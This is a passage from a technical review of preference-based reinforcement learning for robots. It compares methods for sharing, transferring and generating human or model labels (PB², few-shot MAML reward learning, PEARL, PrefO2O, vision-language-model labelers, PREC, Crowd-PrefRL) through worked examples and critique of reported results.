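If the discriminator can't distinguish between the agents, $q$ is 1/3 and the bonus is 0. The bonus is 0.99 if the discriminator assigns the right agent a probability of 90%, and $-1.90$ if it assigns 5%. In the walking and running tasks, the algorithm multiplies the bonus by 0.25 before adding it to the reward.

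An agent could collect the bonus by falling over in a way that no other agent does, so it receives the bonus only while its predicted return is at least about 90% of the reference agent's. After each round of labels, the other two agents restart as copies of the reference agent, and the bonus is off for about 5,000 steps while they adapt to the new reward model.

Behaviours that differ more are often easier to compare. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) showed five people 105 pairs of clips of a simulated four-legged robot and asked which robot's posture was closer to the one in a reference video. When the two were about equally close, people couldn't decide around 60% of the time. When the difference was large, everyone chose correctly.

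Driss and colleagues simulate this difficulty with a teacher that answers at random when the true returns of two segments are within a set percentage of each other. With a 10% threshold, its answer is random for returns of 40 and 41 but correct for 40 and 50. On a two-legged walking task with 100 labels from this teacher, PB² reached a return of about 750, compared with about 350 for PEBBLE and about 400 for QPA, a method whose queries cover only an agent's most recent behaviour. With a perfect teacher, PB² and QPA did about equally well across the walking and running tasks, so most of PB²'s advantage seems to come from avoiding pairs that the teacher can't judge.

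Distinctive clips can still be similar in quality. The 90% rule keeps the agents' predicted returns close together, and if those predictions were accurate, many pairs would fall within the teacher's 10% threshold. The useful comparisons are those where the reward model scores two behaviours about equally but the teacher does not.

When there are very few labels, the results are mixed. The table shows average returns (higher is better) over five runs in an open arena and in a maze. The RUNE method explores where an ensemble of reward models disagrees.

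| Task and labels | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 4 labels | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 |
| Arena, 10 labels | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 |
| Maze, 8 labels | 19 | 31 | 33 | 36 |
| Maze, 20 labels | 146 | 111 | 98 | 90 |

PB² was the best method in the arena with 4 labels and in the maze with 20, but the worst in the maze with 8. In one maze run, QPA's single agent stayed in a poor region that the first labels had happened to favour. One of the three PB² agents found a better route by the 12th label. Comparisons between that route and the other agents' behaviour improved the shared reward model, and by the 16th label all three agents were heading the right way.

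Driss and colleagues found that three or four agents worked best when each round had ten labels. They estimate that this takes three to four times as much computing as a single agent. Their reported times fit that estimate for the navigation tasks, but walking and running took 7 to 21 hours instead of half an hour to 2 hours, roughly a tenfold increase. Ding and colleagues' labelers took 10 to 20 seconds per answer. At that pace, a person could give the 100 labels for the walking task in 17 to 33 minutes, so doubling the number of labels might add less time than training three agents. PB² makes more sense when labels are hard to get or people struggle to tell the clips apart. The researchers tested it only with simulated teachers, and left out Meta-World's arm tasks because those often need 2,000 to 3,000 labels.

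### Learners that join later

Even learners with the same goal can't always share a reward model, because its training data may include too little of how some of them behave. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated running robot together with a reward model, then used the finished model to train new policies from scratch. With the same number of labels, giving the first policy more practice between rounds of questions made it perform better but made the new policies perform worse. The researchers suggest that the labels then came mostly from good running, so the reward model had little basis for scoring a beginner's mistakes.

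This problem doesn't always arise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the test by training new policies on reward functions corrected with feedback. The policies learned well in a pandemic simulation, but in a glucose-monitoring task they got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the correction.

Ding and colleagues collected clips from many different policies, which should help with this problem. But they applied the shared reward only to policies already trained on their tasks, so their results don't show that it could guide an untrained one. Before training a new learner with a shared reward model, a supervisor could compare a few dozen of the learner's early clips and check whether the model predicts the supervisor's choices. If it doesn't, the learner needs some labels on its own clips.

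## Reusing comparisons from earlier tasks and other robots

A learner that joins later may have a task with no human labels yet. Labels from older tasks (source tasks) can still help, since opening a drawer and opening a window both involve reaching a handle, gripping it and moving it. If a reward model already scores this behaviour accurately, a supervisor doesn't have to teach it again. But the source tasks need labels too, so whether reuse saves work overall depends on how many they need.

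### Learning a good starting point

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward model on ten source tasks so that it could learn each new task from few labels. They looked for starting parameters from which a little training produces a good reward model for any one of the tasks. Each new task then gets its own adapted copy. This differs from fitting one reward to all ten tasks, which would give a weight of zero if one task were to open a door and another to close it, as it did for robots A and B.

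Their technique is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). Let $\psi$ be the starting parameters, $D_i$ the labels from source task $i$ and $\mathcal L$ the cross-entropy loss. One training step of size $\alpha$ on task $i$ gives

$$\psi_i'=\psi-\alpha\nabla\mathcal L(\psi,D_i)$$

MAML searches for the $\psi$ that minimises the total loss left after this step, $\sum_i\mathcal L(\psi_i',D_i)$. Because $\psi_i'$ itself depends on $\psi$, the chain rule turns gradient descent on this total into

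$$\psi\leftarrow\psi-\beta\sum_i\big(I-\alpha H_i\big)\,\nabla\mathcal L(\psi_i',D_i)$$

where $\beta$ is a second step size and $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of task $i$'s loss at $\psi$. The gradient on the right reflects the error that remains after adaptation. The factor in brackets reduces the influence of errors that the training step mostly corrects anyway.

Suppose the reward model has one parameter and there are two source tasks, with losses of $0.8\psi^2$ and $0.2(\psi-1)^2$. Minimising the sum of the losses gives $\psi=0.2$, close to the first task's ideal value of 0. With $\alpha=0.5$, one training step closes 80% of the distance to the ideal value for the first task and 20% for the second. MAML therefore starts at $\psi=0.8$, nearer to the ideal value for the second task, on which the model adapts more slowly. Before any adaptation, the total loss is higher at MAML's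 starting point, at 0.52 compared with 0.16 at $\psi=0.2$. After one step on each task, the total is 0.026 from MAML's starting point and 0.083 from $\psi=0.2$.

### Why the reward model starts over after each batch

On a new task, the robot follows a training loop much like PEBBLE's, except that after each batch of answers the algorithm starts again from the reward model's pre-trained parameters and adapts them to all the answers so far.

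MAML optimised only the pre-trained parameters so that a few steps from them lead to a good model. Parameters that have already been adapted may be a poor starting point. The answers also concern different behaviour as training proceeds. The first few about a drawer may show only that the gripper should approach the handle, and a model adapted to them could reward little besides being near it. Later answers concern pulling. Starting again from the pre-trained parameters lets the algorithm fit early and late answers together.

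Hejna and Sadigh tested this with a version that loaded the pre-trained parameters once and then trained normally. It generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the version that restarted from them each time. Adaptation takes at most 40 steps. If the model still predicts fewer than 95% of the labels correctly, it switches to ordinary training.

### Six new tasks

The researchers gave their method one-twentieth of PEBBLE's feedback budget on six Meta-World tasks that the reward model had not seen. A program supplied all the labels. The method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of the tasks, and matched SAC trained on the true reward on every task except pressing a button. PEBBLE couldn't learn a useful policy from the smaller budgets. On three of the tasks, the method did nearly as well with half as many labels.

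The average budget over the six tasks was 817 labels for few-shot learning and 16,333 for PEBBLE. At 5 seconds a label, ten learners with a similar mix of tasks would need about 11 hours of a supervisor's time with few-shot learning and about 227 hours with PEBBLE.

The factor of 20 may overstate the saving, though. Hejna and Sadigh ran PEBBLE only with the same number of labels as their own method and with 20 times as many. If PEBBLE could have learned some of the tasks with five times as many, the saving on those tasks would be a factor of five.

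### When pre-training pays off

The savings on new tasks depend on a very large number of labels from old ones. According to the appendix of *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, each of the ten source tasks has 25 variations, which differ in where the objects and goals are. Each variation has 6,000 comparisons, for a total of 1.5 million labels.

A program computed all of these labels from Meta-World's hand-written rewards, using clips mostly from scripted policies that could do the tasks. At 5 seconds per label, people would have needed 2,083 hours, about a year of full-time work.

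Pre-training pays off once its labels have saved at least as many labels on new tasks. If a new task needs $B$ labels after pre-training and $20B$ without it, each new task saves $19B$, and the number of tasks needed is

$$n=\frac{1{,}500{,}000}{19B}$$

| New task | Labels with pre-training | Labels for PEBBLE | New tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close, Door Close | 200 | 4,000 | 395 |
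| Door Unlock, Button Press | 500 | 10,000 | 158 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 | 79 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 | 32 |

For an even mix of the six tasks, it would take 97 new tasks to save as many labels as pre-training used. Meta-World has only 50 tasks, and pre-training used ten of them, so human-labelled pre-training would use more labels than it saved within the benchmark. If about 15,500 source labels were enough for pre-training, the first average new task would make up for them. Hejna and Sadigh varied the number of labels on new tasks but not the number used in pre-training, so their results don't show whether 15,500 would be enough.

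Pre-training saves human labelling from the first new task if the source labels take no human effort, as was the case here. But producing such labels requires source tasks with known rewards. Hejna and Sadigh suggest, but didn't test, a way to label clips without known rewards for tasks that a robot can already do. For drawer opening, a program could prefer clips from the drawer policy to clips from any other policy.

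### One person training four policies at once

Hejna and Sadigh also replaced the program with a person on the new tasks. Because the two options in a pair chosen by ensemble disagreement often looked the same to a person, they added a "skip" button, chose half of the pairs at random in the Meta-World trials, and let the policy train longer between batches of questions.

One expert user trained policies on four simulated tasks, answering questions for two few-shot policies and two PEBBLE policies in parallel. For closing a window, each policy had a budget of 64 questions, including skipped ones. The user went through all 256 questions in about 45 minutes, or one every 10.5 seconds. For closing a door, the rate was one every 9 seconds. These times include waiting for the robots to train, so the user probably answered faster.

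PEBBLE could not learn to close the window from 64 questions, while few-shot learning could. PEBBLE made progress on closing the door, which an arm can do by slamming into it. The pre-trained reward encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh cite this as a case where pre-training restricted the reward model too much.

The user also skipped fewer questions and answered more accurately when training the few-shot policies on the two Meta-World tasks. Near the end of the window task, a few-shot policy's question showed a closed window next to one that was still open, while PEBBLE's showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. The pre-trained reward had led the arm to interact with objects early on, which made the clips easier to compare.

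These results come from two runs per method with one experienced person. In a separate test, four users familiar with robot learning each gave 48 answers per policy on a simpler task, moving a two-jointed arm to a hidden target. Few-shot learning did better than PEBBLE for all four. Its performance began to fall when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

The method also did better than PEBBLE on a physical Franka arm, using policies trained in simulation with artificial labels. When reaching for two targets, the arm ended an average of 5.6 and 6.1 cm away, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 cm for PEBBLE. When pushing a block toward two targets, it left the block an average of 5.6 and 18.8 cm away, compared with 17.3 and 28.0 cm. But none of these averages met the researchers' standard for success, which was within 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

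### Copying labels from one task to another

Few-shot learning still needs some human answers about every new task. In *PEARL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this by matching clips from the new task (the target task) with clips from an old task and copying the old labels to the new clips. These inferred labels are called pseudo-labels.

A drawer clip and a window clip are hard to compare directly, because the same number in the two recordings can describe different objects. PEARL compares distances within each task instead. If two window clips are far apart, the drawer clips matched with them should be far apart too. Let $d_s$ and $d_t$ be the distances within the source and target tasks, and let $T_{ij}$ be the share of the match between source clip $x_i$ and target clip $y_j$. The algorithm looks for the matches that minimise

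$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'}\big|d_s(x_i,x_{i'})-d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\big|^2\,T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

with the condition that every clip contributes its full share. This is a form of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost.

Suppose the supervisor preferred window clip Q to window clip P. The first drawer clip's match is split 0.8 to P and 0.2 to Q, and the second's is split 0.1 to P and 0.9 to Q. The score for preferring the second drawer clip is $0.8\times0.9=0.72$, and the score for preferring the first is $0.2\times0.1=0.02$, so the pseudo-label marks the second clip as preferred. Since some pseudo-labels will be wrong, PEARL's reward model also predicts how uncertain each reward is.

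But distances alone can't show which end of a scale is better. Suppose three clips show a window closed, half open and fully open, so that the distances between them are 1, 1 and 2, and three clips of a drawer have the same distances. Matching the closed window with the closed drawer fits perfectly, but so does matching it with the open drawer, which would reverse the labels. Real clips are rarely this symmetrical, but the correct match may fit only slightly better than the reversed one.

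PEARL also requires the source and target robots to have the same kinds of actions, which rules out many transfers between different bodies.

### PrefO2O: matching pairs in a shared space

The newer *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) translates clips into a common form, then matches pairs of clips instead of single clips. It uses 100 human labels from each source task and none from the target task.

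Each task has its own input network, which converts states and actions to a standard size so that robots with different numbers of joints or sensors can use the rest of the system. A shared network turns each clip into a short list of numbers, $z$. For a labelled pair of clips, A and B, PrefO2O computes the difference $\Delta z=z_A-z_B$. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it, maps this difference to a point in a shared latent space.

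Several training objectives shape the space. One requires good reconstruction. Another pushes the points from each source task toward a similar average and spread, so that it is hard to tell which task a point came from. A third requires that a small network can recover the supervisor's answer from the point. PrefO2O trains a reward model on $z$ at the same time.

On the target task, the robot starts with this reward model and follows PEBBLE's training loop, with pseudo-labels in place of a supervisor's answers. The algorithm matches each new pair of clips with labelled source pairs by the same kind of optimal transport that PEARL uses. The matched pairs then vote, with votes in proportion to their shares. For target pair $j$, the confidence weight is

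$$w_j=\max_{\ell}\left(\frac{\sum_i T_{ij}\,[\text{label}_i=\ell]}{\sum_i T_{ij}}\right)\times\exp\!\left(-\frac{E_j}{\bar E}\right)$$

where $\ell$ can be "A", "B" or "no preference". $E_j$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error for the new pair, and $\bar E$ is its average error on source pairs. A large error suggests that the pair is unlike anything in the source data. The reward model's loss on each pair is multiplied by $w_j$.

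Suppose a new pair matches three source pairs, labeled A, A and B, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The pseudo-label is A, with a confidence of 0.9. If the reconstruction error equals the source average, the manifold weight is $e^{-1}=0.37$ and the final weight is $0.9\times0.37=0.33$. If the error is three times the average, the final weight is 0.045. Even a pair that looks like a typical source pair keeps only about a third of its weight, so the weights matter mainly relative to one another.

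The 0.9 measures how much the matched pairs agree, not the probability that the label is correct, because the pairs can all agree when the match is wrong. Swapping A and B in every pair leaves the distances between the values of $\Delta z$ unchanged, so PrefO2O, much like PEARL, can get the direction of the preferences backwards.

### How well the copied labels worked

Wang and colleagues tested PrefO2O on five Meta-World tasks, two arm tasks from another simulated benchmark (Robosuite) and one walking task. A Meta-World task usually drew on three others, with 300 human labels in total, which take 25 minutes at 5 seconds each. PrefO2O beat the other transfer methods on every task and had the highest pseudo-label accuracy on all three benchmarks. The resulting policies succeeded, so reversed matches can't have been common.

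PrefO2O also matched or beat two methods with access to the true reward, SAC and PEBBLE with a simulated teacher. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to starting with a trained reward model instead of an untrained one. That could explain a win over PEBBLE, but SAC uses the true reward from the first step and doesn't learn a reward model. Perhaps the learned reward was easier to learn from than the hand-written one.

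When source and target tasks came from different benchmarks, and so from robots with different bodies (embodiments), PrefO2O's performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. One might expect a larger loss because the algorithm has to start with an untrained input network if the new robot's states and actions don't fit an existing one. The first matches then depend on that network's arbitrary output, and the network learns from the labels those matches produce.

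On a physical Kinova arm, policies trained in simulation with PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. Policies trained with PEARL succeeded in 2 of the stacking trials and 1 of the container trials.

The shared space seems to capture general qualities of movement. Wang and colleagues found that points on opposite sides of the preference boundary differed most in how much closer the gripper got to the object, then in how direct the path was, and least in smoothness. People probably want these qualities in most arm tasks, which is why labels about them transfer.

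But without target labels, a robot has no obvious way to learn what the new task is. From labels about windows and buttons, it can learn to reach for the door handle, but not whether the owner wants the door open or closed. Meta-World's observations can include the goal position, which would help because a preference for moving objects towards their goals could transfer. Hejna and Sadigh hid the goal, so their robots could learn it only from labels. A door in a home has no marked goal position, but one answer from the owner could be enough to tell the robot whether to open or close it. PrefO2O lists entirely new kinds of preference as an open problem.

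### Was the few-shot retest fair?

Wang and colleagues also tested Hejna and Sadigh's method, which did poorly on every task. They gave it the same 100 human labels from each source task as PrefO2O, plus 100 from the target task.

This is a fair test and a useful result for a team that can collect only a few hundred labels. With three source tasks, the few-shot method had 300 labels for pre-training, one five-thousandth of the 1.5 million that Hejna and Sadigh's appendix gives for the original experiments. Liu and colleagues independently give the same figure, but *PrefO2O* puts the original requirement at roughly ten thousand labels across ten tasks.

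The retest also cut the variety of tasks in pre-training, from 250 combinations of task and goal to three tasks. MAML has to learn what differs between tasks and what stays the same, and three tasks may be too few for that even with many labels for each. The retest also used only 100 target labels. Hejna and Sadigh had used 500 for pressing a button and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole, so 100 might have been too few even with full pre-training.

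The retest is therefore weak evidence about which method is better when source labels are plentiful. A direct comparison would give PrefO2O and the few-shot method the same 1.5 million artificial labels. A test with 10,000 or 20,000 source labels would be even more useful, because human-labelled pre-training for few-shot learning could become worthwhile at roughly that scale.

### One reward for videos of different robots

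Reward models that score video don't need to reconcile different joints and sensors. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) collected comparisons between videos of agents with different bodies, including pairs that showed two different bodies doing the same task. They then used the learned reward to train an agent whose body was not in the videos.

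They started from XIRL, an earlier method that learns from videos of successful attempts. XIRL turns each video frame $s$ into a list of numbers $\phi(s)$ and rewards a robot for getting close to $g$, the average of the videos' final frames. This fails when some of the videos show unsuccessful attempts, because their final frames pull $g$ away from the real goal. Mattson and colleagues' X-Prefs keeps the same form of reward, but takes $g$ from known goal states and fits $\phi$ to human comparisons:

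$$r(s)=-\lVert\phi(s)-g\rVert^2$$

The goal $g$ makes almost no difference. A flexible network can learn $\phi(s)=\phi'(s)+g$, which cancels $g$ and leaves the reward $-\lVert\phi'(s)\rVert^2$. This reward can take any value up to zero, and the upper limit hardly matters because subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the predictions for clips of equal length. X-Prefs is therefore almost the same as fitting an ordinary reward model to the pooled comparisons, and the two performed nearly identically in experiments.

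Mattson and colleagues also tried learning $\phi$ from rankings of three videos and then computing the goal. Methods that used human feedback often produced rewards that worked for the new body, but they did worse than methods trained only on good demonstrations. A later summary, *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* (Mattson, 2026), describes this work as a step towards several different robots using one learned reward. That is a more modest goal than transfer between tasks, since all the videos showed the same task.

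### Letting a vision-language model answer

Another way to reduce the number of human labels needed is to have an AI model answer the comparisons about the new task. Vision-language models take images and text as input, so a written instruction can specify whether the door should be open or closed. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) gives such a model two images and a description of the task. It first prompts the model to describe and compare the images, then prompts it again with that analysis to get a label.

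Two robots can reach the same final position by very different routes, so a final image can hide important differences. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) draws the gripper's path on top of the final image, which improved label accuracy by about 15–20% on Meta-World tasks. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) asks a vision-language model for absolute ratings instead of comparisons.

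Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, show the model three frames from each clip and train the policy directly on its answers. Their method, PLARE, collected 10,000 labels in about 10 hours, or 3.6 seconds each. This is no faster than the contractors of Christiano and colleagues, but it takes no supervisor time. The table shows success rates in percent for policies trained on stored data. The last column is for a policy trained the same way as PLARE's but with oracle labels.

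| Task | RL-VLM-F | PLARE | Oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 67.4 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Sweep Into | 65.1 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Plate Slide | 49.0 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| Door Open | 65.2 | 70.9 | 85.0 |
| Average | 61.7 | 70.0 | 78.3 |

Policies that imitated the stored data without any labels succeeded 51.9% of the time on average, so the model's labels were clearly useful. On two tasks they were about as good as the oracle's, but on the other two, policies trained on them succeeded 14 to 19 percentage points less often than policies trained on the oracle's labels.

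*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines evidence from a vision-language model, which receives selected frames, and a language model, which receives the recorded states and actions as text. It queries each model several times, changing the order of the clips, and combines how often the answers agree with their average confidence. If four of five answers favour clip A with an average confidence of 0.9, equal weighting gives a combined confidence of $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.8=0.85$.

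When the two models disagree, a set of weighted rules favours the vision-language model if the clips look very different and the language model if the movements differ more in steadiness. Giving all the evidence to one model worked poorly. PRIMT also has a language model write programs that produce plausible attempts at the task, so that early comparisons include more than aimless movement.

Across eight simulated tasks, PRIMT beat RL-VLM-F and was competitive with PEBBLE trained on true-reward labels, which it beat on two tasks. Wang and colleagues list the cost of running the models as a limitation. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini cut the cost by 94%, but performance fell by 16–26%.

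It isn't yet clear whether copied labels or model-generated ones are better. PrefO2O beat RL-VLM-F, but the labeller was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The tests also left out PRIMT, which has the same first two authors as *PrefO2O* and had already beaten RL-VLM-F. *PrefO2O* reports that RL-VLM-F's label accuracy fell to a small fraction of its earlier level when the source labels came from a different robot, which is odd because RL-VLM-F doesn't use source labels.

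## Sharing comparisons between robots that serve different people

Robots that do the same task may still have owners who want different things. One person with a powered walking aid may care most about saving energy, and another about staying upright. Pooling these owners' labels is as risky as pooling labels from robots with different goals, but learning a separate reward for each owner means using only that owner's few labels.

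*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (July 2026) proposes a compromise called PREC, which sorts users into a few groups and learns one reward per group. Having few policies also makes it easier to comply with regulations. In the United States, makers of powered medical exoskeletons must validate the software, analyse its risks and evaluate it clinically. A company might manage this for five policies, but could hardly do it for a separate policy for each customer.

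### How PREC groups users

Users of PREC mark single clips of 50 steps as good or bad, so their labels are not comparisons. The same grouping method could work with comparisons if the Bradley–Terry formula supplied the probability of each answer. PREC works in five steps:

1. A network called the encoder learns to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. It trains on everyone's clips but ignores the labels, so labelling mistakes can't affect it.
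2. The company chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm trains one small reward model per group on the encoder's output.
3. The algorithm checks how well each reward model predicts each user's labels, and assigns the user to the group whose model does best.
4. It retrains each reward model, mainly on the labels of its own group, then returns to step 3. It does this eight times.
5. A standard offline algorithm trains one policy for each group.

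In step 3, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities that each reward model assigns to a user's labels. Suppose a user has given three labels. Model 1 assigns them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, with a product of 0.504. Model 2 assigns them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, with a product of 0.12. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the user belongs to group 1 with a probability of $0.504/(0.504+0.12)=0.81$.

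Small differences between the models' predictions add up over many labels. If model 1 gives each of 50 labels a probability of 0.7 and model 2 gives each 0.6, group 1 is about 2,200 times as likely as group 2. A few dozen labels can therefore be enough to place someone in a group, even if they are too few to train a good reward model from scratch.

In step 4, labels from outside the group also count, with a weight of 0.05, which keeps a reward model from overfitting when its group has few members. With 30 users and 50 labels each, a group of ten has 500 labels of its own, and the 1,000 outside labels count as 50. A group of two has 100 of its own, and the 1,400 outside labels count as 70, so the reward models for the smallest groups depend most on other people's labels.

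PREC's advantage in grouping users grows with the number of groups. The researchers measured grouping quality with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when users resemble their own group much more than the nearest other group. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternatives scored 0.62. With five, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27, even though that alternative was given the three features that determined users' preferences. The alternative estimated each user's preferences separately before forming groups, so each estimate used only 50 labels.

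### Three measures of welfare

To compare ways of serving many people, the researchers give each user a utility between 0 and 1, which measures how well the robot's behaviour matches that user's preferences. They then combine the utilities in three ways:

- Utilitarian welfare is the average utility.
- Nash welfare is the geometric mean. For three users, that is the cube root of the product of their utilities.
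- Egalitarian welfare is the average utility of the worst-off 30% of users.

Suppose a company with three customers can choose between three sets of policies. With so few customers, the worst-off 30% is the worst-off customer.

| Utilities of the three users | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | **0.70** | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.67 | **0.65** | 0.50 |
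| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** |

Each measure ranks a different option highest. Utilitarian welfare ranks highest the option that leaves two customers very satisfied and one badly served. Egalitarian welfare ranks equal treatment highest here, even though two people would be better off with either alternative. Nash welfare favours the option between these two because a low utility reduces a product more than a sum.

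### One reward each, one for everyone, or a few

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 users, all of them programs. Each program scored clips on three features, such as energy efficiency, posture and regularity of gait, and marked a clip as good if the weighted score was above 0.5. The researchers leave tests with real people and physical robots for later.

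With 50 or 100 accurate labels per user, PREC with three or five groups achieved the highest welfare by all three measures on every robot. The results were broadly similar when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

A further test on Hopper, the one-legged robot, varied the number of labels per user from 10 to 500 and compared PREC with its two extremes, a separate reward for each user and one pooled reward for everyone. With 10 to 50 labels per user, PREC generally did much better than both. With 500, separate rewards gave the highest utilitarian and Nash welfare. The pooled reward gave the highest or nearly the highest egalitarian welfare when labels were scarce, but its performance fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels per user.

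The advantage of separate rewards at 500 labels fits a simple model. Suppose estimating a person's preferences from $n$ labels gives an expected squared error of $1/n$. Pooling 30 people's labels reduces this to $1/(30n)$, but adds a fixed error because individuals differ from the average. Assume this fixed error is 0.02 for the whole population and 0.004 within a group of ten similar people.

| Labels per user | Error with own reward | Error with group of ten | Error with everyone pooled |
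|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.020 |

More labels reduce the error from having too little data, but not the error from averaging over people who disagree. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons works best until each person has given enough labels to train a separate one.

This model doesn't explain why the pooled reward got worse with more labels, since the error in the last column never rises. The researchers attribute this to increasingly diverse and conflicting preferences, but the number of users stayed at 30. Perhaps a vague reward learned from few labels produced behaviour that everyone could tolerate, and a more precise one let the policy specialise in what the majority liked. The test covered only one simple robot, so the decline may not occur in other settings.

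At 5 seconds per label, giving 500 labels would take each user about 42 minutes. Many owners would probably accept that for a device they use every day, so for a robot as simple as Hopper, the work of validating policies is a stronger reason for grouping than the shortage of labels. Grouping could save people much more time on arm tasks that need thousands of labels per reward, but PREC has no results on arms.

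A method can achieve higher welfare than others and still serve users poorly. On the four-legged Ant, PREC's utilitarian welfare averaged 0.468 and its egalitarian welfare only 0.165, so the worst-off nine users got little of what they wanted. For one of the reduced versions tested on Ant, the reported Nash welfare (0.421) is higher than the utilitarian welfare (0.413). This must be an error, because Nash welfare is a geometric mean, which can't exceed the ordinary mean of the same numbers.

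### Error and disagreement

Several people may also label clips for one learner, to share the work or to correct each other's mistakes. The right way to combine their answers depends on why the answers differ.

Suppose 15 people want the same thing, and each chooses the correct clip 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is correct 95% of the time. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 11 people want a robot to run fast and 4 want it to jump high. They would vote 11 to 4 for a clip of a good run over a clip of a good jump. The first group could easily split the same way, but here the four minority votes accurately reflect what those people want. A majority vote discards them as if they were mistakes, and adding more people in the same proportions makes the outcome look more certain.

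Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, prove that adding supervisors helps with one problem and not the other. In each of $K$ rounds, $M$ supervisors compare the learner's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Each supervisor's probability of preferring the learner's clip can deviate from the ideal probability by a total of at most $\omega$ over all rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret is at most

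$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$$

With 10,000 rounds and $\omega=50$, the regret bound is 150 for one supervisor, 100 for four and 60 for 100. The part due to random error shrinks with more supervisors, but the part due to systematic error stays at 50. No algorithm can avoid the systematic part in the worst case. An algorithm that treats all labels as unbiased can have regret of up to about $\omega\sqrt K$, which is 5,000 here.

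The theory uses a single ideal standard for everyone, so it treats a minority's different wishes as imperfections. People with different wishes keep deviating throughout training, so their $\omega$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the guarantee becomes useless.

### Weighting the votes of a crowd

We can distinguish error from disagreement about the goal only by comparing people's votes across several questions. If people make independent mistakes, the dissenters change from question to question, but if they disagree about the goal, the same people keep dissenting together. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) used this pattern to weight people's votes without knowing any correct answers.

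Their method records answers as $+1$ or $-1$ and calculates how strongly each pair of people's answers vary together. If person $i$ is correct with probability $a_i$, both answers are equally common and mistakes are independent, the covariance between two people is

$$(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$$

Reliable people therefore agree with one another more than unreliable people do. The algorithm weights each person's vote using the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which ideally gives weights proportional to $2a_i-1$. For three people who are correct 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the ideal weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The first person then always decides the result, so the weighted vote is correct 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

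In practice, the method needs more than these three people. The matrix also contains the variance of each person's own answers, which makes the weights more equal. With just these three, the weights would be about 1.3, 1 and 1, so the two less reliable people could still outvote the more reliable one.

Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 people, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by up to 4 percentage points, and the advantage grew when reliability varied more within the crowd. They then trained policies on three walking and running tasks with two crowds of 15. Weighting led to higher returns on all three tasks with the crowd for which it had improved accuracy by about 4 points, but made little difference with the other crowd.

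This accuracy takes a lot of human time because everyone has to answer every question. At 5 seconds per answer, a label from 15 people takes 75 seconds, and 1,000 labels take almost 21 hours. If the same people had each answered different questions, they would have produced 15,000 less accurate labels in the same time. The experiments did not compare the two approaches.

Chhan and colleagues also simulated 11 people who wanted Hopper to run forward and 4 who wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, the weights separated the two groups, and most of the minority's weights were negative. A negative weight makes a vote for one clip count as a vote for the other. This is sensible for someone who has confused the buttons, but it would reverse the votes of people who prefer jumping.

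The groups therefore need separate votes. With 110 runners and 40 jumpers, an automatic clustering method found the two groups from the weights. Voting within each group then produced no label errors for the runners and about 1% for the jumpers.

After 100,000 steps, the method could no longer find the groups. The robot had learned to run and jump well together, so the better clip for one group was usually better for the other too. People can agree on one set of clips without sharing a goal, and the groups could disagree again if the robot's behaviour changed.

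### Choosing whom to ask

If one person's answer is enough, the learner can get by with fewer labels if it chooses the right person to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that asks the teacher whose answer should most reduce the expected error in the reward. A similar choice arises in fleets whose supervisors differ in skill.

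Each teacher has a known rationality, $\beta$, which the Bradley–Terry formula multiplies by $\Delta$, the reward of option A minus the reward of option B.

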